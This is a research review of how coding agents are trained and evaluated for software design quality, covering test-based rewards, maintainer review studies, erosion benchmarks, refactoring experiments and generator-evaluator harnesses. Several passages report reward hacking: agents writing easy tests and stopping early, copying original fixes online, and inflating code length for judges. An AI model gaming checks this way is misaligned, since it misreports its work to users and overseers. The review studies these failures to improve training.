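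Training on pass or fail may also affect when an agent stops. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guessed which tests the grader would run, wrote a few easy ones and stopped as soon as those passed. They didn't cheat, but they left the real requirements unmet. Fu found that forcing the agent to continue in a crude loop helped a lot. This is encouraging for review loops, but it is one practitioner's account, without figures. An agent with this habit would probably approve the invoice program in review, since it passes the tests.

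### What human reviewers find in code that passes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of Claude's patches (proposed sets of changes), each for a different task, and judged none ready to merge.

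| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that the passing patches would still need 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. This is a rough estimate by people who don't maintain the projects.

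Only the last row describes a problem close to design quality, and it applies to just two of the four patches that passed. The tests didn't measure the other problems either, but many would be easier to fix. An agent that forgot the documentation can add it when told, while code that is hard to maintain may need restructuring.

A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

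METR used that 68% as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 points lower than their test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Code quality accounts for only part of this gap. Maintainers also rejected patches because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, faults that the tests missed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of patches that passed the tests (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

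Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have solved many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Rewards beyond tests

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software. Rewards from running the code were the most common throughout that period. Other papers rewarded similarity to a reference, such as a human-written patch, or used a model trained to score outputs. The use of learned scores grew fastest.

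Additions to coding rewards seldom target design directly. PPO-Coder adds a reward for matching the structure of a reference program, and Posterior-GRPO adds a model's score for the quality of the agent's reasoning. Rewarding similarity to good human code may improve design indirectly, because the agent's program takes on some of that code's structure. But it also penalises an equally good program that is organised differently.

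The survey probably understates how common plain test rewards are, since it left out papers that used a general success signal without analysing it. Masud and colleagues recommend making any other score conditional on the tests, so that a high readability score can't make up for wrong results. Posterior-GRPO does this by counting the reasoning score only when the code works.

When an automatic measure of quality is the only reward, agents can learn to write trivial code, because a static analyser finds few problems in a program that does almost nothing. Kadam found reports of agents doing this.

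### What a good reward would need

The Qwen Team proposes three criteria for a reward. It should be scalable, meaning practical to compute for every run in training; faithful, meaning it reflects what the user wants; and robust, meaning it stays accurate while training pushes the model towards higher scores. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges can cover more, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

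The team tried to improve on plain tests in four ways. The first experiment kept the tests and added a monitor that penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Over three sets of problems, the share solved without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, and the share solved with one fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. Adding the two shares together shows that the total pass rate fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%. Someone who looked only at test results would have picked the model that cheated. (The monitor also defined what counted as a shortcut, so any it failed to detect are in the 60.5%.)

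For web pages, the team used model judges with rubrics. Judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more and more of it. A judge that scored recordings of a script clicking through the page worked better as a reward and didn't have this effect.

Another experiment used feedback from the company's own engineers as they worked with a coding assistant. A model labelled more than 500,000 exchanges by whether the engineer seemed satisfied. Training on these labels raised the score on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations. The engineers' feedback should be able to cover design, because they have to work with the code afterwards. But 78% of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the task or misunderstandings of it, so at most 22% were about anything else, including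 structure.

Finally, the team had an agent inspect and score whole codebases. They judged this evaluator by comparing its scores with the results of the projects' original tests, and chose its instructions partly on that basis. Training on the runs it approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random runs. This shows that the evaluator can predict whether code works, but not that it can recognise good structure, because an evaluator that ignored structure could have matched the tests just as well.

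The team argues from this work that no fixed reward can remain adequate. Any reward only approximates what people want, and the model finds more of the places where the two differ as it improves, so developers have to keep updating the reward. The formula for the advantage gives another reason, because the model learns nothing from a fixed set of tests once every run passes.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor during training, but the main comparison was with no monitor. A comparison with a monitor that was never updated would show how much the updates mattered.

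The team also acknowledges that pass-or-fail rewards can't distinguish a fix for the underlying cause from a workaround that hides the symptom. It leaves developing a reward that can make this distinction to future work.

### Ranking the code that passes

Three months later, Dong and colleagues described such a reward, which Xiaomi used in training its MiMo-V2.6 models. Tests still decide which runs pass. A grading agent then compares the passing runs at each task and gives each one a mark from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

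| Criterion | Weight in the initial ranking |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the existing code | 10% |

Each passing run gets a factor f between 0 and 1, based on its marks and any serious problems. The run's new advantage is its old advantage multiplied by f and divided by the average f of the passing runs. This moves credit from worse code to better code without changing the total.

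Suppose the four passing invoice programs get factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, and the last program contains the three-hundred-line function. Each program's advantage of 0.75 is multiplied by its factor divided by the average factor, about 0.79. The last program's advantage therefore falls to 0.38, while the best program's rises to 0.95. Training still reinforces the long function, but less than half as strongly as the best alternative.

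These criteria describe a good patch, which is not quite the same as a good design. The grader penalises unrelated refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). If the task is to add a second discount to a long function, an agent that first splits up the function may lose marks for unnecessary changes. An agent that makes only a small edit may score better, although the next change will be even harder.

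Dong and colleagues compared this reward with plain tests, starting from the same model. After 28 training steps, the model trained with quality ranking scored 62.2% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, while the model trained with plain tests scored 50.2%. Claude Opus 5 also judged both models' code on 30 tasks, using the same five criteria. The average quality score was 4.03 out of 5 for the model trained with quality ranking and 3.70 for the other.

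The model trained only on tests had been getting worse for several steps before the final comparison, which may explain part of the difference in quality. The improvement was clearer in precision, unnecessary changes and side effects than in consistency with the existing code, which is probably the criterion closest to design. Nobody extended the programs to see whether the better-rated ones were easier to change.

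### What poor design reveals about the reward

Leading developers don't publish everything that goes into their rewards, so people who say a model's training didn't reward good design are usually inferring this from the code the model writes. Poor code is weak evidence for that claim if there are other good explanations for it.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of writing poorly structured code if its reward left structure out, and a 60% chance if the reward covered it. Someone who considers both equally likely, and then sees poorly structured code, should raise the probability that the reward left structure out from 50% to only 57%. (These numbers are invented.)

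One rival explanation is that pretraining text probably contains few records of how a design choice worked out five years later. A model could be trained on thousands of invoice programs without learning which ones were easy to change.

Missing context is another possible explanation. The Qwen Team notes that the real purpose of a change can depend on private discussions and project conventions that the task description leaves out. This is less likely to explain the results of METR's first study, because METR had checked the tasks and the two projects hold their discussions in public. The agent could still have failed to look for the conventions.

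Design may also just be difficult. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so even experienced people don't apply one clear standard. If a developer had used those verdicts as a reward, the agent would have received a very noisy signal about design, and its designs might have stayed poor even though the reward covered them.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the reward and keep everything else the same. Dong and colleagues' experiment comes close, since both models started from the same weights and trained on the same kind of tasks. A lack of examples or context would have affected both models, so it can't easily explain why one wrote better-rated code. The plain test reward probably contributed to the other model's lower ratings. A more convincing experiment would compare the two models before either began to decline,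 and have programmers make a further change to the code each had written.

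## What happens to software design when agents extend and rework their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 15 models' software designs hold up under change by having an agent write a program and then extend its own code several times.

### Building on earlier decisions

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. A checkpoint describes what the program must do at that stage. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint, and again at the fifth.

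At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new description and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The description covers only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests. In the main runs, the prompt called for a program that fully met the description, with no mention of structure.

No model passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. If only the tests for behaviour that the description states or shows are counted, GPT-5.5 passed at 66.8% of checkpoints.

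### Calculating erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC(f) is its number of lines of source code. Then

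erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the three-hundred-line function in the invoice program contains 39 decisions, so its CC is 40. It is the only function, so erosion is 1. Now suppose an agent moves parts of it into eight new functions, each with 25 lines and three decisions. The old function keeps 100 lines and 15 decisions, so its CC is 16 and its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. Each new function has a CC of 4 and a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the eight together have a mass of 160. Only the old function is above the threshold, so erosion is 160/320, or 0.5.

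Splitting the old function again could bring the erosion score down to zero, but so could cutting the program into tiny fragments. A program with a low score therefore has no overgrown functions, but it may still be badly divided into parts.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern, are duplicates, or both) / (all lines)

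Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, drawing on code they had seen agents write, accepted good practice and complaints on social media. Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of these patterns or are duplicates. If 60 of the invoice program's 300 lines match a pattern, 45 are duplicates and 15 are both, counting those 15 once gives 90 lines and a verbosity of 0.30.

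### How the programs decayed

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the last version, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which contained two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. One small helper function would have removed the repetition.

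Most of the rise in verbosity across the benchmark also came from copying. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines matching a wasteful pattern grew by only 0.3%.

Newer models did not always write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex to 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus, it rose from 0.70 in version 4.5 to 0.75 in 4.6 and 0.76 in 4.7.

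### Comparison with human projects

Code that people maintain may also decay, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Rise in verbosity per step | Rise in erosion per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |
| Human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |

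The human averages don't depend on a few famous projects. Average erosion was 0.33 for hobby projects and 0.37 for the most popular ones.

The difference in growth rates is harder to interpret. For an agent, a step is a whole new set of requirements, while for a human project it is the change between two sampled commits, which could be large or tiny. The verbosity rules may also catch agents' wasteful habits better than people's, since some of the rules came from watching agents. Verbosity rose in human code too, in 68% of the projects with enough data, not far below the figure for agents. The contrast was clearer for erosion, which rose in 53% of human projects.

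It is also unclear how much erosion affects the next change. Erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. This weakens the case for erosion as a measure of extensibility, at least over a handful of changes. The harm might appear only after many more changes, or affect human readers more than agents, but the benchmark doesn't test either possibility.

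### Naming the bad patterns in advance

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts with three of the models. One listed patterns to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting, long if-else chains and variables used only once. The other gave a similar list and told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it.

| Model | Prompt | All tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
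|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Patterns to avoid | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Patterns to avoid | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
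| GPT-5.5 | Patterns to avoid | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

With the list of bad patterns, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average. So the model could write code with far fewer overgrown functions, but didn't under the basic prompt. Part of the improvement may be superficial, because the list names several things the two measures count.

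The share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. The results include only one run of GPT-5.5 with each prompt, so some of the drop may be chance, and GPT-5.3 Codex's share didn't fall with the same list. If the drop is real, one possible cause is the list's instruction to avoid "extra defensive checks", since some hidden tests cover errors and unusual inputs.

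The programs started out better, but their structure mostly kept getting worse. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of bad patterns, ended with better-structured code than it started with.

This experiment tested instructions for writing code, not a review pass afterward. The plan-first prompt comes closest to a review pass because it ends with refactoring, but it has no separate critique step. For all three models, it reduced erosion less than the plain list did.

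The results still matter for review loops, because a fair test of review would include the list in the first prompt. A review of GPT-5.5's code would then have to improve on an erosion of 0.21, not 0.49. Similar requests had little effect on complexity in Kadam's experiments, so the result must depend on the model, the task or the wording. The list did not stop the decay, but a review after each checkpoint might, since the agent would see how much a function had grown. The experiment did not test this.

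### Refactoring the same code five times

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested repeated rework directly in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They took 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a public collection of algorithms and had GPT-5.1 rework each one five times with the same prompt, "Refactor this code for improved readability." On each pass, the model saw only the latest version.

In the first pass, the model kept only 45% of the lines unchanged, although the files already followed good practice and a careful editor might have left most of them alone. In the next four passes, it kept 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73 and gained methods (the Java name for functions). Line and method counts both levelled off from the third version onward. Almost all comments inside the code disappeared.

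The researchers also made copies of the files, removing the comments from some and replacing names with meaningless ones in others. These copies also stabilised under repeated refactoring. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised an idea of the most readable version of a program.

The evidence does not quite support that conclusion. The shrinking changes show that the model has stable preferences, but the researchers mainly measured how much the code changed, not how easily people could read it. A model with a fixed bad habit would also make smaller changes over time. Removing comments may be one such habit, and the researchers themselves recommend protecting comments that are useful to people.

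Each refactoring pass also broke a few programs, and a prompt that emphasised names could lead the model to rename things back and forth.

Still, this loop came much closer to settling than the code reviews that kept producing new complaints. This may be because a model asked to improve a program can return it almost unchanged, whereas a model asked to find faults is under some pressure to name one. This suggests that the first two passes on the invoice program would do most of the restructuring, and that a long function still there after the second pass would probably remain after the fifth.

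Peitek and colleagues also describe CodeQUEST, an earlier system with an explicit review step. GPT-4o assessed code for readability, maintainability, security and other qualities, then revised it. The system improved 41 of 42 programs, mostly in the early rounds. Because the same model judged and revised the code, its scores alone would prove little, but they agreed more closely with standard analysis tools than a baseline's scores did.

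### What agents change when they refactor

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 commits by coding agents to Java code in 1,613 real projects. In 26.1% of the commits, the message stated an intention to refactor and the code was actually refactored. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of all the commits, so the results mostly describe one tool.

The researchers compared these intentional refactorings with earlier data on refactorings by people. Renaming variables made up 7.6% of the agents' changes and 3.3% of people's, while renaming parameters made up 4.9% of the agents' and 3.0% of people's. The invoice program needs a method extracted, which means moving part of a function into a new one, but this made up only 3.0% of the agents' changes.

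More than half of the changes by both agents and people were "high-level", a category that covers changes to how a class or function appears to the rest of the program, including ones as minor as renaming a function. Overall, agents and people made similar kinds of changes, though a slightly larger share of the agents' changes were small local edits.

The refactoring reduced the size and complexity of classes by a small but statistically significant amount. It did not consistently reduce the number of code smells, which are signs of poor design such as duplicated logic or overly large classes. This may not be specific to agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study by Cedrim and colleagues in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a smell and more than 30% introduced one.

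The data also can't show what the agents would have done on their own. Developers may give agents routine tidying and do the harder restructuring themselves. If so, the many renamings would reflect what people asked for as much as what agents can do.

### Applying every review comment at once

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these studies to a full cycle of review and revision. The researchers collected 465 pull requests that coding agents had written for 246 projects. Four review agents examined each one, covering security, performance, design and logic. A fifth agent received all their comments and applied fixes in a single pass. The researchers ran this process with three models. None was reviewing its own session's work, so this is closer to review by another model than to self-review.

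They measured structure with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that a program calculates from code smells such as complex functions, deep nesting and duplicated logic. The median change after the fixes was exactly zero for all three models.

| Model | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 201 | 158 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3.6 | 87 | 206 | 168 | −0.026 |
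| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 222 | 136 | −0.008 |

Declines outnumbered gains for every model, but Gullstrand Heander and colleagues don't treat this as a finding because they hadn't planned to test for it. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three worked on the same pull requests.

Several features of the study made a large change in the score unlikely. The reviewers had to confine themselves to problems that the pull request introduced or exposed, while CodeHealth covers whole files. The median file in the worst-scoring group of pull requests was 2,146 lines long, so repairing a few lines would make little difference to the score. Only one reviewer in four dealt with design, and the researchers did not check whether the comments were right or the fixes good. The result therefore shows that a general review did not improve structure as a by-product.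 A reviewer assigned specifically to split up a long function could get a different result.

The reviewers did respond somewhat to poor structure. In an exploratory analysis that controlled for the amount of code, code with twice as many smells received 10 to 19% more comments. The CodeHealth score did not predict the number of comments, perhaps because the score has a floor, so a very bad file can gain many more smells without scoring much lower.

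Reviewing and fixing unhealthy code also took more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each additional point of CodeHealth went with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for file size. This fits the results of SlopCodeBench, where the number of lines predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion did. An agent that writes two thousand lines where five hundred would do probably makes its own later work more expensive, even if every function is short.

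One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which makes the CodeHealth tool. The team registered its main analysis in advance, which limits how much that affiliation could have shaped the results on cost. They also cite earlier work by Borg and colleagues in which AI refactoring broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code. If that holds generally, AI refactoring is most likely to break the programs that most need it.

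### Security under repeated refinement

A revision can make a program tidier and pass all its tests, yet leave it less secure. Suppose the invoice program checks that an order file comes from a permitted folder before opening it. The check looks redundant because every test uses a permitted folder. If an agent removes it, the code will be less complex and still pass the tests, but a user may be able to make the program read private files.

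Orlanski and colleagues cite some evidence that refinement introduces defects that correctness tests miss. It includes research by Chen and colleagues on hidden security decline in iterative refinement, and by Dristi and Dwyer on whether refactored code still behaves the same. They also cite Cotroneo and colleagues' finding that overall complexity can fall while vulnerabilities increase, so a better structure score is not evidence of safety.

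It is harder to say how much security declines per pass, or whether the decline continues. None of the studies described here on erosion, readability, refactoring or CodeHealth measured vulnerabilities before and after repeated rework. The review team in the CodeHealth study included a security reviewer, but nobody checked whether the reviewer's comments led to safer code. Contrast Security's loop failed to repair a security fault, which is different from creating a new one.

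SlopCodeBench's list of bad patterns would be useful for testing this, because its advice against extra defensive checks could lead an agent to remove a necessary one. An experimenter could add a known set of security checks to each program and count how many remain after each round of simplification.

### When a person keeps asking for simpler code

*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, an August 2026 post on John D. Cook's website, gives a developer's account of doing this work by hand. The developer used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 through Codex, mostly on Python code, and found that the agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as necessary. In one session, writing a few hundred lines took half an hour, and shortening and simplifying them took another four hours. Sometimes the agent failed to simplify the code at all.

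The faults resembled those the benchmarks measure. The agent wrote similar helper functions in different parts of a program instead of sharing one. It did not split up files on its own, even when they exceeded 10,000 lines, and it gave some functions 10 to 20 inputs that could have been grouped into a single concept.

When the developer objected that some functions were hard to understand, the agent agreed that the code was "naming implementation mechanics instead of stating intent". That describes the fault well, but a model may agree with a complaint whether or not it is justified. A hard design problem gave better evidence of ability. When the developer asked GPT-5.6 in its Ultra setting to examine the problem closely, the model produced an object design (a division of the program into parts that match the things the program deals with) that suited it well.

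This is one person's experience with one company's models, and the developer expects better guidance files to remove many of the problems. Like the prompt experiment, it suggests that these models can design better than they usually do. But the developer noticed that the code was too long, decided which simplifications were worthwhile and kept asking for them for four hours. A model reviewing its own code would have to do all of that itself, and the good design shows only that a model can sometimes write the better version when asked.

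## Giving the reviewer criteria, examples and measurements

The developer who spent four hours simplifying an agent's code supplied judgement that the agent didn't apply on its own. A written list of criteria, a few scored examples or a measuring tool might supply some of that judgement with less human effort.

### Refactoring with and without a measuring tool

In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor each of 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contests twice. The agent ran on one open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

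In the basic run, the agent had instructions to find maintainability problems, fix them, reread the result and repeat until it found no more. This is a self-review loop with no outside information. In the guided run, a static analyser found the problems and gave the agent a list of the file's code smells, with the severity and location of each, and the file's CodeHealth score. The agent never saw the tests in either run.

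| Language | Run | Passed the tests | CodeHealth rose | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Basic | 62.1% | 30.6% | 17.6% |
| C++ | Guided | 59.8% | 69.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | Basic | 77.2% | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| Java | Guided | 68.6% | 81.8% | 54.8% |
| Python | Basic | 82.4% | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| Python | Guided | 78.7% | 77.2% | 60.3% |

With self-review alone, up to a third of runs produced a working program with a better score. Adding the tool raised that share by 21 to 26 percentage points.

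The tool also changed the kinds of edits the agent made. In Java, renaming variables made up 41% of the basic agent's changes and extracting methods only 6%. With the tool, these shares were 16% and 45%. The guided agent made fewer than half as many changes overall, but by these shares it made about 34,900 extractions, against 11,100 in the basic runs. On the invoice program, the basic agent would probably rename things inside the three-hundred-line function, while the guided agent would learn that the function exceeded the tool's 70-line limit and start moving parts of it out.

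Hagatulah and colleagues suggest that the model could already restructure code but didn't do so without a concrete target. The design supports this fairly well, since both runs used the same weights and the tool reports where a code smell is without writing the fix. But the experiment can't show which part of the guided set-up mattered, because the prompt, the tool and the check after each round all changed together. In the few sessions the researchers read, the basic agent typically made one patch and stopped, although its prompt also told it to look again. Some of the gain may therefore come from the tool keeping the agent working.

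The guided runs broke more programs, but the small drop in C++ may have little to do with refactoring. In 575 guided C++ runs, the connection to the tool crashed before the agent had finished any refactoring, and the researchers counted these runs as failures. Without them, the guided pass rate would be 63.5%, slightly above the basic one, although the crashes were more common on longer files, which might have failed anyway. Excluding crashed runs barely changes the result for Java, where the loss was largest.

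The guided agent was less likely than the basic one to produce a working improvement on badly structured files, those with starting scores below about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python. These thresholds are rough, since only ten Python files started below 6. When a guided refactoring of such a file passed the tests, it improved the structure much more, with a median gain of 3.29 points in C++ compared with 1.25 for the basic agent.

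### Measures the agent was not shown

CodeHealth was both the agent's target and the main measure of its success, and one of the researchers works for the tool's maker, CodeScene. So it matters whether the gains appear on measures the agent couldn't see.

The hidden tests are one such measure, and the guided agent did worse on them. Another is RefactoringMiner, a program that compares two versions of a file and lists the refactoring operations between them without using CodeHealth. It produced the counts of extracted methods, so the restructuring was real. But it counts a clumsy extraction the same as a good one, so the counts don't show whether the restructuring improved the code.

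Many seem to have been clumsy. In the Java programs, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825 under guidance, and by 161% in the basic runs. The agent tended to move code out of a long function and then pass in every variable the code needed as a separate input. In the invoice program, this could produce a short tax function with nine inputs, which is hardly easier to change. The analyser also checks for this smell, so the agent could improve its overall score while making one of the listed problems worse.

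Nobody extended the refactored programs to test whether they had become easier to change. The experiment therefore shows that a model can act on a structural measurement, but almost all of its evidence that the design improved comes from that same measurement.

The reviewer's priorities can also affect qualities that aren't its main focus. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) built a loop for web pages in which one critic examined a screenshot and another turned its comments into changes to the code. The second critic's prompt put visual problems ahead of code quality. After three rounds, a model judge scored pages by a small model, Distill-Qwen-14B, 8.7% higher overall but 3.2% lower on code quality. Code quality scores rose by more than 6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model may improve code quality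 even when the reviewer emphasises something else, while a weaker one can make it worse.

### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a case study by Rajasekaran, one of its developers. It describes a harness (the software that runs agents and passes work between them) that uses separate agents to produce work and to judge it. The study had no controlled trial, and the person who wrote the criteria also judged the results.

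The first experiments were on web page design. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both agents:

- Design quality: the page feels like a coherent whole with its own mood and identity.
- Originality: there are signs of deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and default components.
- Craft: the spacing, typography, colours and contrast are technically sound.
- Functionality: users can understand the page and complete their tasks.

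The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed score breakdowns, to bring its judgement closer to the developer's preferences and reduce drift in its scores between rounds.

The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again in a different style. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

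Scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better overall, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run, and the designs tended to become more complicated over the rounds. In one run, for a museum website, the ninth version was polished but predictable. In the tenth, the generator discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The run would have ended before this change if it had been limited to fewer than ten rounds, but a single example that the developer chose for being notable is weak evidence of how often this happens.

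Rajasekaran then used the same approach to build whole applications with Claude Opus 4.5. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, and the generator built the program in stages. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program, and the stage failed if its score for product depth, functionality, visual design or code quality fell below a threshold.

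A single agent and the harness each built a program that lets people make video games. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced a playable version at more than 20 times the cost. The harness also had a planner, which turned a one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. Code quality was one of the criteria, but the account includes no results for it.

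The evaluator was still lenient after the two roles were separated. In early runs, it would find a real problem, reason that the problem was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Human judgement therefore shaped the evaluator through the criteria, their weights, the scored examples and these corrections. Rajasekaran doesn't report how well the evaluator would have done with only some of them.

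When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the program after the generator had finished building it. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could already do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

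That limit can differ from one quality to another. A current model can presumably write a working invoice program without help, so an evaluator that checks the totals would add little, but one that checks the structure might still be worth using.

### Criteria in the first prompt

The generator had the criteria from the start, and Rajasekaran noticed that even its first pages, made before any evaluator feedback, were clearly better than pages made without the criteria. The phrase "museum quality" alone pushed the designs toward a similar look. Some of the apparent benefit of review therefore comes from better instructions, as it did when Huang and colleagues moved a requirement into the first prompt and when GPT-5.5 was given a list of bad patterns to avoid.

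Separating the effect of the criteria from the effect of the review requires testing at least four versions of a system: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. *MACGen* (2026) comes close to this design for secure code. Its system uses GPT-4o as a planner, a security adviser and a reviewer, and the researchers tested every combination of these roles. The table gives the share of tasks for which the code both worked and was secure.

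| Other agents present | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Gain from review (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 62.2% | 11.8 |
| Planner | 54.6% | 65.6% | 10.9 |
| Security adviser | 66.4% | 66.4% | 0.0 |
| Planner and security adviser | 68.1% | 70.6% | 2.5 |

The reviewer looks very useful on its own, but most or all of its benefit disappears once the adviser is added. The percentages fit a set of 119 tasks, so the last gain would be three tasks. The adviser is an additional agent, so its effect isn't purely that of a fixed list. Security also has well-known rules that an adviser can state in advance, while some structural faults may become visible only once the code is written. Even so, this result is the clearest reason not to credit a reviewer with an improvement that advice could have produced.

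*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the criteria only at the revision stage. It has 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Models revised their answers up to four times with no help, with the whole checklist, or with a list of the items they had failed.

| Model | Help with revision | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions |
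|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

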